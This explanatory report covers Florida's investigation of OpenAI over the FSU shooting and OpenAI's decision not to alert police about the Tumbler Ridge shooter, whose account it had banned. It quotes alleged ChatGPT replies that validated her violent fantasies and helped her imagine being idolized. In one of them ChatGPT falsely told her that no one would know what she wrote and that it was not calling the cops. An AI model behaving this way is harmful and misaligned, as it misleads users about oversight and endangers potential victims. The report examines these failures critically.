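- all policies and internal training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm others or themselves;
- policies over the same period on cooperating with police and reporting past, present or future crimes, with the dates of any changes;
- organizational charts for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT;
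- everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

Uthmeier also said he would demand all the information on Ikner's account, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* (2026).

These demands don't closely match the theory that ChatGPT helped the gunman. The published list is mostly about how OpenAI handles threats and when it calls the police, whereas an investigation of that theory might be expected to cover how the company tested ChatGPT's answers about weapons. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) took the request for "internal training materials" to cover the training of the model itself, which would fit the theory better, but the phrase more naturally means instructions for staff.

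Publicity probably did more than new evidence to start the investigation. Campbell's office had the conversations by July 2025, but nine months passed before anyone announced an inquiry into OpenAI. Uthmeier then acted within weeks of the conversations' publication. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the subpoenas as an escalation made partly at the request of the Morales family, whose lawyers had just said they would sue OpenAI. But Uthmeier's prosecutors work separately from Campbell's and may not have read the conversations earlier, which could also explain the delay.

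OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy but said "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". She said the company had contacted police after the shooting and was still cooperating, but her account did not cover the period before the attack. The Florida Phoenix asked OpenAI how its reporting system worked and when it had contacted police about Ikner. OpenAI answered neither question. It therefore remains unknown whether a classifier had flagged his account before April 17, or whether anyone had read it.

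### Why the legal theory is untested

A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, according to a guide to criminal liability for generative AI from the law and policy site Just Security. In the Florida case, the answers came from ChatGPT, which cannot have a guilty state of mind in the legal sense. People at OpenAI can, but none of them is known to have seen Ikner's questions before the shooting. Ramsden and Loring (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, call the state of mind the central challenge for prosecutors and describe the investigation as one of the first public attempts of its kind by a US state.

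Uthmeier argues, correctly, that holding corporations liable for crimes is not new, but the precedents are not close to this case. Asianet Newsable notes that the cases against Purdue Pharma, Volkswagen, Pfizer and Exxon involved direct decisions by the companies' leaders or staff. OpenAI's employees decided how to build ChatGPT and what it should refuse, but none of them decided to tell Ikner how to use his shotgun.

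A commentary in the Daily Journal predicts that people at OpenAI will defend themselves much as a man named Lauria did in California in the 1960s. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but the court would not infer from this that he meant to further their business. OpenAI could say that it knew far less about Ikner than Lauria knew about his customers. But the court also suggested that knowledge might count for more when the crime is serious, which could weaken the defense in a murder case. Florida would still have to prove that OpenAI had that knowledge.

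Uthmeier's remark about profit suggests a different argument, that managers understood the general danger and released the product anyway. This would be easier to prove, but it fits the accomplice law badly because an accomplice normally has to intend the crime. Florida's manslaughter law covers extreme carelessness, so a charge under it would not require proof of that intent. But causation would be hard to prove, because Ikner made his own decision to shoot and could have found nearly everything ChatGPT told him in a few minutes of searching.

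Experts quoted in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) considered a prosecution realistic but deeply complicated. They seem more likely to be right that it is complicated than that it is realistic. A murder charge against OpenAI would be very hard to prove unless the subpoenas turn up someone who knew about Ikner in particular.

On September 8, 2026, with the investigation still open, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026) in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. Rohrer (2026) reported the same plan in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*. The proposal suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough, although a prosecutor might want a clearer statute even if he thought he could win without one. The new penalties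 could not apply in the FSU case, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct under criminal laws passed afterwards.

No charges against OpenAI or its employees had become public by early December 2026. Florida has moved faster in civil court. It sued the company on June 1 and sought in late September to stop its development work (WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026)).

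### The case against Ikner

The court has moved Ikner's own trial to June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. It had first planned the trial for November 2025, then for March 2026, then for October. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

In spring 2026, Ikner's public defender said the "overwhelming volume" of evidence, including the ChatGPT log, made the state's timetable hard to meet, ClickOrlando (2026) reported. The defense has to read all of it because a passage that prosecutors ignored might help Ikner. His year of suicidal messages, for example, could matter to jurors deciding whether to sentence him to death.

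Florida's two sets of prosecutors also need the log for different purposes. Campbell's office can use it to show that Ikner planned the attack, while Uthmeier's has to show that ChatGPT contributed to it. The more persuasively Uthmeier argues this, the more material he gives Ikner's lawyers to argue that their client was not solely to blame.

### Helping and warning

Whether ChatGPT helped Ikner and whether OpenAI should have warned someone about him are separate questions, and the timing of his messages affects them differently. ChatGPT needed only to connect his question about when the union was busiest with what he had asked earlier that morning, and it could have refused to answer within seconds. For a warning to the police to work, a classifier would have had to flag the account, a reviewer to read it and judge the danger imminent, and officers to find Ikner, all in less than three hours.

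The conversations before that morning contained much less to report. Published accounts of them describe despair, resentment and a fascination with notorious killers, but no threat to attack anyone. Four months after the shooting, OpenAI said its policy was not to refer suicidal users' conversations to the police.

So the case that ChatGPT should have refused to answer is stronger than the case that OpenAI missed a chance to warn the police. A refusal would have barely inconvenienced an innocent user. It might also have achieved little, since Ikner could have searched for the same facts on his phone, but a warning that reached the police by ten o'clock could have saved two lives.

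The law also treats these failures differently, because helping is an act and failing to warn is an omission. American criminal law punishes an omission only where there was a legal duty to act. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI told a federal court that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what Ikner planned. It made that argument in a civil suit by a victim's widow, where it has also raised a free-speech defense.

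This may explain why Uthmeier asked for so many documents about threats and police referrals. Even if failing to alert the police was not a crime, the documents could show what OpenAI knew. If a reviewer had read Ikner's messages and left the account open, prosecutors could argue that the company kept answering a man it knew to be dangerous. Nothing public suggests that this happened in Florida, but OpenAI's staff did read the Tumbler Ridge killer's messages months before that attack.

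Prosecuting companies for what their reviewers knew would have the awkward side effect of making a company that employed no reviewers, and so knew nothing about its users, harder to charge than one that had tried to look.

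## Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI saw and why it did not call the police

OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages eight months before her attack. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia, and was 17 when she used ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI closed her account that June because of what she had written about violence. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed eight people and herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack. The company admits all of this, so the dispute is about whether its staff had read enough in June to justify calling the police.

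The details came out over ten months. Soon after the attack, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) cited unnamed sources to describe an argument inside the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version on February 26 in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. Most of the conversations were not public until December 8, when people suing OpenAI filed complaints that quote them. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a judge had refused to keep the quotations sealed.

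### Spring 2025

*'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a conversation from spring 2025 that the victims' families quote. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out an attack with many victims, or attacking the police. It allegedly answered that dark thoughts without any intention to act on them were more common than people realized. That answer would comfort someone frightened by their thoughts, but she replied that hers did not frighten her. She wrote that she enjoyed them and sometimes thought about "actually doing bad things, I just haven't." The next morning she asked whether wanting to be a terrorist was a normal sexual fantasy, and ChatGPT allegedly treated it as a valid one.

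She mentions no victim, place or date in these messages, but she does reject the harmless explanation, which a reviewer would want to know. She almost certainly wrote them on the account OpenAI closed in June, because she opened her second account after losing the first. It isn't public whether the reviewers read back that far or saw only the messages the software had flagged.

### The June review

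Over several days in June, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. An automatic system flagged the account, and human reviewers then examined it. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned her.

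OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. O'Leary's letter covers the flag, the review and the ban. The company also acknowledged that it had considered alerting the authorities, both in an email quoted in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) and in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). The size of the debate and the split between staff and leaders come from the newspaper's unnamed sources. They spoke after eight people had died, when an employee who had wanted to call the police had more reason to speak up than one who had not. Their account is good evidence that staff disagreed, but weaker evidence of how many took each side or how firmly anyone argued.

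British Columbia's government makes a stronger claim in its own lawsuit, that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended contacting police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province cites OpenAI whistleblowers who had spoken to The Wall Street Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting. The province also had not seen the conversations from OpenAI when it sued in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

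Thirty people who were at the school that day, including students, teachers and a principal, sued earlier the same month. They accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They would need internal messages or testimony to prove that motive. OpenAI's stated reasons for not calling the police are privacy and the harm that an unnecessary police visit can do.

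### The test OpenAI applied

In June 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". This slight difference in wording could change the decision about an account like this one, because someone who enjoys imagining a massacre and can get guns may be a risk even if she has planned nothing.

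O'Leary's letter suggests that reviewers were in practice looking for an attack plan. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. If the old criteria depended heavily on those details, a user could describe gun violence for days without meeting them. Futurism complained after the shooting that it was still unclear how OpenAI decided whether a risk was imminent.

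The leaders' decision can be defended. If "imminent" means within hours or days, they were right that the threat was not imminent, since the attack came eight months later. Requiring imminence also makes sense because predictions about what a teenager will do next year are much less reliable than predictions about tonight, and many people who write violent fantasies lose interest in them. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes people and their families. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, which represents victims' families, discusses the company's point that a police visit can distress a young person. This was a reasonable concern, since Van Rootselaar was a minor with mental health problems.

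The anger about privacy can't have influenced the decision, because it broke out two months later.

### What the police already knew

The main argument against the decision is that the police had information OpenAI lacked. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. An officer who had removed those guns would have been much less likely than an OpenAI reviewer to wonder whether a description of a shooting was fiction.

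OpenAI's test required its staff to judge from the chat text whether a threat was credible, whereas the police could have checked the threat against what they knew. In Darren Zhou's case, that kind of check later found the menacing texts.

Van Rootselaar also left warning signs outside ChatGPT. She had posted pictures of herself at a gun range and made a game on the gaming platform Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says the game was set in a shopping mall. The pictures and the game became widely known only in the days after the attack. A referral in June would have given investigators a reason to look for them earlier.

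OpenAI could also argue that a call to the police might have led only to another visit that changed nothing. Local officers already knew that she was unwell and that there had been guns in the house, and this had not prevented the attack. Nobody knows whether a call would have saved anyone. But the police history can't have been the company's reason for not calling, unless its staff knew about the earlier visits.

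A rule broad enough to cover her account would also have covered others like it, and OpenAI has not published how many there were. But a company can't have a dozen people debate every flagged account, so hers was probably unusual even among those that reached human reviewers. If so, calling the police about every case that divides a dozen employees would affect few families, which weakens the argument from false positives.

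O'Leary conceded that under its newer criteria OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. That makes it hard to blame the decision on missing information, because the messages OpenAI had in June would have been enough under those criteria. Hindsight may have influenced this answer, since no company could easily tell a government minister, two weeks after eight deaths, that it would again decide not to report such an account. Altman later apologized in a local newspaper for not alerting the police.

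O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so that work started before the shooting. It is less clear when the looser test took effect. If reviewers were already using it by the winter, they could have rechecked accounts banned under the old test and might have referred the shooter's. O'Leary did not describe any such review.

Alerting her mother instead was not an option in June 2025, since OpenAI's parental alerts began that September and covered only self-harm.

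### The second account

Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system to detect people who come back after losing an account for violent activity, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only when her name became public after the shooting, and then gave it to the police.

O'Leary did not explain why the system failed. Recognizing a returning user is difficult if she gives different details. But OpenAI had a second chance to notice her, because its software scores conversations for violence regardless of who is typing, and it had flagged her in June based on what she wrote. Perhaps she wrote less openly on the new account, or the software scored her messages just below the level that triggers a flag. Or the software may have flagged the account and reviewers let it pass. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the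 levels at which its systems flag possible violence, which would make most sense if the software had scored some dangerous messages too low.

The ban may have left everyone worse informed, because OpenAI could no longer monitor the account and, without a referral, nobody else took over. Leaving the account open to monitor it would also have been hard to justify, because ChatGPT would have kept answering her. Banning the account and referring it to the police would have avoided both problems.

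### February 10, 2026

Van Rootselaar first shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother (some reports say stepbrother) at the family's home. At Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which she had once attended, she killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant. She had two guns, according to The New York Times (2026). At least 25 people were injured. One of them, Maya Gebala, had been trying to lock a library door. Her family's lawsuit says she suffered a catastrophic brain injury and paralysis on her right side.

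OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the attack, once it learned of the shooting. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP confirmed this to reporters but did not comment on whether an earlier call would have helped.

### What the complaints quote

The magazine Mother Jones published the first detailed description of the conversations in September 2026. The article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), so readers could not check it. The amended complaints are better evidence because they quote the chat log directly, and OpenAI, which has the same log, can point out any misquotation to the judge. However, the lawyers who wrote the complaints chose the passages that help their clients.

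Those complaints allege that Van Rootselaar played out a school attack with ChatGPT dozens of times, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports allegations that it wrote violent stories for her and gave her practical help with a weapon. About six months before the attack, she asked whether people online would idolize her afterwards, and ChatGPT allegedly helped her imagine that they would. The filings also describe advice it gave her on the day of the attack, according to Owen's *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (2026).

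Some exchanges came close to meeting even OpenAI's strict test. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms. She asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, in the neighboring province of Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. She also discussed a high-rise in Calgary. In the messages about the mall she gave a target and an intention, and elsewhere she had said that she had the means, but she did not say when she would act.

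Johnson does not say when the shooter wrote those messages. If she wrote them before the June ban, it is hard to accept that OpenAI saw no credible planning, unless its reviewers never read them. If she wrote them on the second account, the June decision is easier to defend, but OpenAI's failure to detect her return is more serious. The complete chat log should show when she wrote them, but the court had not made it public by December 8.

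The families also quote ChatGPT telling her that she was arming herself and that her plans were "not hypothetical". This doesn't show that OpenAI's safety software had judged her dangerous, because a chatbot's replies often take on the tone of the conversation, and this one reads like dialogue from a thriller. But the reply does suggest that the danger was visible in what she had typed, so a classifier could probably have flagged the same passage.

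When she asked what would stop her from attacking the mall, ChatGPT allegedly replied, "I'm not calling the cops," and added that she could tell it anything and no one would know. The second statement was false, because OpenAI's reviewers could read the exchange if the software flagged it. ChatGPT has no part in that process and had no information about whether anyone would read the exchange. Users have little reason to doubt what a company's product tells them about their privacy, but if she had already lost one account by then, she had better reason than most people to know that the statement was wrong.

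### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures do not necessarily contradict the complaints, because ChatGPT could have refused those requests and still written the stories and given the advice that the families describe. OpenAI's count of referrals to help in Adam Raine's case had the same weakness.

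The refusals are a better defense against the claim that ChatGPT helped the killer than against the claim that OpenAI should have noticed her. If the 1,800 refusals occurred between the start of April 2025 and the day of the attack, they would average almost six a day. Probably few ordinary users are refused that often. She may have been using ChatGPT for longer, and the total may include refusals unrelated to violence, such as those for sexual requests. But if a large share concerned violence, OpenAI's software was repeatedly detecting dangerous requests, and a simple count of them could have brought her back to a reviewer's attention.

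The figures are hard to judge without knowing how many messages she sent in total and how many of the refusals came after the ban. The staff who debated her case could have seen any refusals from before June. Any later refusals would mean that ChatGPT kept turning down requests from someone OpenAI believed it had removed.

OpenAI itself says that at least some of her use came later. The plaintiffs say that updates to ChatGPT in fall 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that after a run of "safe completions" (answers that leave out the harmful part of what a user wants), she complained about the newer versions and said she would switch to another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Her complaints at the time that the updates had made ChatGPT less useful to her are a good answer to the plaintiffs' claim. OpenAI's reply also shows that,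 months after the ban, she was still using ChatGPT and its safeguards were responding to what she typed, though OpenAI had not yet discovered who she was.

The fall in use doesn't show that she had become less dangerous. She may have continued her planning with another company's chatbot, as she said she would, and the filings describe ChatGPT conversations on the day of the attack.

The charge of selective quotation may be fair. But until early December, OpenAI was asking the court to keep the quoted passages hidden, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company also chose which totals to present, and readers can't check them against the log. Bot Mutiny cites the news site TechCrunch as observing that OpenAI, in its defense, does not necessarily deny that ChatGPT wrote what the plaintiffs quote.

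### Were there other unreported cases?

Another allegation is that OpenAI's staff were worried about several accounts, including Van Rootselaar's, that the company never reported. The Wall Street Journal's February article does not support this, because it describes a debate about her account alone. Edelson, a law firm suing OpenAI, says it has asked how many similar situations the company knew about and "decided to bury", but the question isn't evidence that such cases exist.

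The allegation is still plausible. OpenAI applied the same strict test to everyone in June 2025, and it later loosened that test because dangerous users do not always reveal a target or a date. The old test probably missed more than one account that the new one would catch, but that would not show that leaders ignored employees' complaints about particular users. OpenAI does not publish the number of cases in which staff recommended a referral and leaders refused, which would help show whether this happened.

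## The reaction in Canada and the changes OpenAI promised

The public first heard about OpenAI's June 2025 decision on February 20, 2026, ten days after the attack, when The Wall Street Journal described the argument among the company's employees. By the next day OpenAI had confirmed that its staff had considered a police referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) explained the policy on referrals by quoting OpenAI's August 2025 blog post, which was still the version the public knew. Within a week OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had already loosened that rule.

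### The first week

On February 23 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. He wanted the company to explain its safety protocols and its threshold for reporting a possible threat (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The ministers of justice, public safety and culture joined him for the meeting the next day. They had expected concrete proposals and said afterward that they were disappointed. Solomon said that "of course a failure" had occurred (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). He also said he would hear OpenAI's plans before he and the other ministers turned to legislation (Global News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

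David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national standard that would set a minimum threshold for reporting users to the police and apply to every AI company. Companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", he told reporters, especially when they face no consequences for missing them. He said OpenAI's changes were "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge. The police already had the shooter's chat log, and Eby expected its contents to come out eventually through some kind of public inquiry, CP24 reported.

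On March 3 the province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest that would consider the role of AI. By July some of the families had sued OpenAI in California, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026).

### What OpenAI promised on February 26

Ann O'Leary's letter to Solomon, sent two days after the Ottawa meeting, made four commitments. The first was to keep strengthening the referral criteria, and much of the work O'Leary described there had already happened. OpenAI had brought in experts on mental health, behavior and policing to help it decide when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk. Mental health and behavioral experts were now helping to assess difficult cases. The new part was a promise to continue this work with the Canadian government, using what the company had learned from Tumbler Ridge, and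 to be more open about its reports to police.

The second commitment, a direct point of contact with Canadian police, came from the ministers. It could speed up referrals, because reviewers in California may not know which officers to phone about an urgent threat in a small Canadian town. It would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI decided not to call anyone.

OpenAI also promised to direct distressed users to help near them, such as a local helpline, when it knows where they are. This may benefit people who want help but don't know where to find it. It would probably have changed little for the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to her more than 500 times, by OpenAI's count.

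The last commitment was to get better at detecting banned users who come back, as the shooter had, starting with those who pose the highest risk. Of the four commitments, this one responds most directly to a failure in the case. Outsiders will find it hard to check, since only OpenAI can count the returning users it catches and those it misses are hard for anyone to count.

### How the new referral test differs from the old one

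The most important change in the letter is that a user can now meet the referral test without stating a target, means and timing. The table applies the old and new tests to three invented accounts. The old test's column is inferred from O'Leary's letter because OpenAI has not published the instructions its reviewers used in June 2025.

| Invented account | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A man names a school, says he has a rifle and writes that he will attack on Monday | Passes: target, means and timing are all there | Passes |
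| Over several days, a teenager describes shooting people and says she enjoys the thought, but names no place, weapon or date | Tends to fail, because there is no plan to point to | Can pass, if reviewers and experts see other signs of danger |
| A novelist asks for help with a chapter about a gunman and discusses plot and dialogue | Fails | Should fail |

The second account resembles what is publicly known about the shooter's messages in June 2025, which OpenAI says it would now refer.

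OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" but changed what can count as evidence of such a risk. The hard part is judging whether a risk is imminent. Reviewers no longer need a stated date, which is the most obvious evidence that an attack is near, so without one they have to rely on other signs. These might include increasingly frequent messages, a recent gun purchase, or a goodbye. OpenAI has not published the signs it uses.

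The June account also suggests that OpenAI now uses "imminent" more broadly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so if OpenAI would now refer that account, its reviewers can't be using the word to mean within days, unless the messages contained signs of urgency that nobody has made public. In plainer terms, the new test might be whether there is a serious risk that could become an attack at any time.

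The looser test will also catch more harmless people. A bullied teenager who writes revenge fantasies but would never act on them may look much like the second account in the table. Under the old test, the missing details kept both the teenager and the future killer from being reported to the police. Now reviewers have to tell them apart from text alone, and a mistake can send police to a family's home.

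### When OpenAI changed the test

The Canadian outcry cannot have caused OpenAI to start loosening its referral test. O'Leary wrote that the company had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", and the letter came only 16 days after the shooting and six days after the first press report.

The exact date is still unknown. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes had taken effect, but the company did not answer. O'Leary's wording could include some final adjustment in the two weeks after the attack, though it would be a strange way to describe a change that began then. The account also comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in telling angry ministers that it had already fixed the problem. But an earlier date also made its failure to recheck banned accounts look worse.

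Pressure from earlier cases may have played a part. By the fall of 2025 OpenAI was facing the Raines' lawsuit and press coverage of the killing of Suzanne Eberson Adams. But neither case was about a threat that reviewers had read and decided not to report, and the loudest complaints about the referral policy, in August 2025, were that it went too far. If OpenAI loosened the test in the following months, it did the opposite of what those critics wanted. It also does not seem to have told its users. Anyone who looked up the policy on February 21 would have found the August post, which referred to an "imminent threat" and did not mention flexible criteria.

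The outcry in Canada got OpenAI to disclose more. Without it, the company might not have explained the new criteria that month or admitted that a banned user had come back. The ministers can also be credited with the police contact, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was creating it at their request.

### More promises in March

Solomon spoke to Sam Altman by video on March 4 and came away with a longer list. Much of it repeated the February letter, as BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* pointed out. The additions, as Solomon described them, were these:

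- OpenAI would apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged, and report to the RCMP any that it should have referred;
- it would give the government a report on its new systems for finding high-risk users and people who repeatedly break its rules;
- it would look at how to include Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing when it reviews high-risk cases involving Canadian users.

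Solomon also planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to examine OpenAI's work and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

The review of old cases was potentially the most valuable of these promises, because a looser test normally helps only with conversations flagged after it takes effect. Without the review, anyone OpenAI had banned under the old test, as it banned the shooter, would stay unreported. When BetaKit asked about the call, OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the referral criteria and the attention to local context but did not specifically confirm the review. Solomon's statement is therefore the only firm evidence that Altman agreed to it.

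Eby held his own call with Altman the next day. Altman agreed to apologize to the town, and OpenAI was to help prepare recommendations for a federal reporting standard, according to Ground News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier* (2026). Eby wanted a federal standard because he didn't trust companies to set their own, but this agreement gave OpenAI a part in designing it.

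Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, objected in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (2026) that the company's promises were taking the place of government oversight. Solomon's decision to hear OpenAI's plans before turning to legislation gives this some support. In the minister's defense, a company can change its procedures in weeks, while a new law takes much longer, and he was also preparing legislation. But he had no obvious way to make OpenAI keep its promises.

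### What Canadians wanted companies to report

Polls found wide support for compulsory reporting but less agreement about what companies should report. In mid-March, the Angus Reid Institute, a nonprofit polling organization, asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. In the institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), 32% wanted reports even when the activity was only "potentially" illegal, 45% wanted them only when it was illegal, 9% opposed any requirement and 15% were unsure.

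Older people were much more likely to choose the broader duty. Among people 55 and over, 43% of men and 46% of women chose it, compared with 17% of men and 25% of women under 35, who have probably used chatbots more. Men aged 35 to 54 were the most likely to oppose any duty, at 19%.

The most popular answer, requiring companies to report only illegal activity, might not have covered the case that prompted the question. Describing violent scenarios to a chatbot is not usually a crime, so a company under that rule could have closed the shooter's account in June without reporting her. Fewer than a third of Canadians chose the broader duty, which would probably have covered her. But respondents may not have seen the difference, because the question did not distinguish between discussing an illegal topic and doing something illegal.

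A survey by the business news site The Logic (2026) found that 77% of responding subscribers would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, although nearly all had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy. The survey has a similar problem, because business readers who choose to answer don't represent the country. Its finding is also limited to "imminent" violence, the word OpenAI had relied on when it decided not to call the police.

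By June, 68% of Canadians wanted government to regulate AI heavily even if that slowed development, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026). Three-quarters doubted that any government could keep up with the technology.

Michael Geist, a privacy scholar at the University of Ottawa, warned against a lower, mandatory threshold for reporting users. He told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that chatbots, unlike email, are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Her point is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT says to a disturbed user, but a weaker reason to report the user, whose messages are as private as emails.

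Geist's comparison also leaves out child sexual abuse material, which technology companies already report in large numbers. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the US clearinghouse for tips about child sexual exploitation. But an abuse image is itself illegal, so a reviewer can report it without predicting what anyone will do. Geist's concern is strongest for a duty to report possible violence, because it would require companies to guess how a person will act.

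### Altman's apology

Altman's letter to the town, dated April 23, appeared the next day, seven weeks after he had agreed to write it. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) printed it in full. Altman explained the delay by saying that he, Eby and the mayor, Darryl Krakowka, had agreed the community needed time to grieve. The day before the letter came out, Krakowka told a press conference that he did not know when to expect it.

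"I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," Altman wrote, referring to the account OpenAI banned in June. He did not explain the decision, mention the second account, or discuss how ChatGPT had answered the shooter. He promised to keep working with governments to prevent another such attack but announced no new measure. A lawyer would probably have advised him to write even less, because the family of a badly injured girl was already suing OpenAI for negligence.

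Eby shared the letter on social media and called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families", according to CP24's *OpenAI CEO deeply sorry for not warning police* (2026). The mayor had no comment on the letter's contents. His district issued a press release acknowledging that the letter existed, Tumbler RidgeLines reported.

### What OpenAI has carried out

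OpenAI published the looser criteria on April 28, four days after the apology appeared. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) used almost the same words about target, means and timing as O'Leary had used in February, but did not mention Tumbler Ridge. ChatGPT users in other countries could now read the current test on OpenAI's website rather than in a letter to a Canadian minister.

The same post covers two of the other commitments. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shows users crisis services for their area, and that when it bans someone, it may close that person's other accounts and take steps to prevent new ones. These statements don't show how well the measures work.

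OpenAI seems to have set up the police contact. In April, Turki (*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026) reported that the company said it had created a direct channel.

OpenAI took longer to keep its promise to be open about police referrals. On October 30, eight months after the letter, it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 and that it would publish a Community Safety Report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the company gave no breakdown, so the number of Canadian cases is unknown. It is also impossible to tell from the total what the looser test changed, because OpenAI gave no comparable figure from before it.

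Less is known about the promises Solomon announced in March. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published the result of a review of old cases, or even confirmed that one took place. If the review found people whom OpenAI should have reported, OpenAI may have told the RCMP privately, and there could be good reasons to keep names and details secret. But a count would not identify anyone, and it would show how many other users the old test had missed.

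British Columbia alleges that the promised reforms never came, according to Tech Times UK's report on the province's September lawsuit, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That is too sweeping as a description of all the promises, because OpenAI had by then published its new criteria and said it had set up the police channel. It is a fairer complaint about the commitments that only the company can verify.

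The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation related to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, The Canadian Press reported on October 30, the same day the company published its referral figure. The federal privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies are hard to investigate when they have no office in Canada, and OpenAI had none in February.

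## The lawsuits over a duty to warn and the release of the logs

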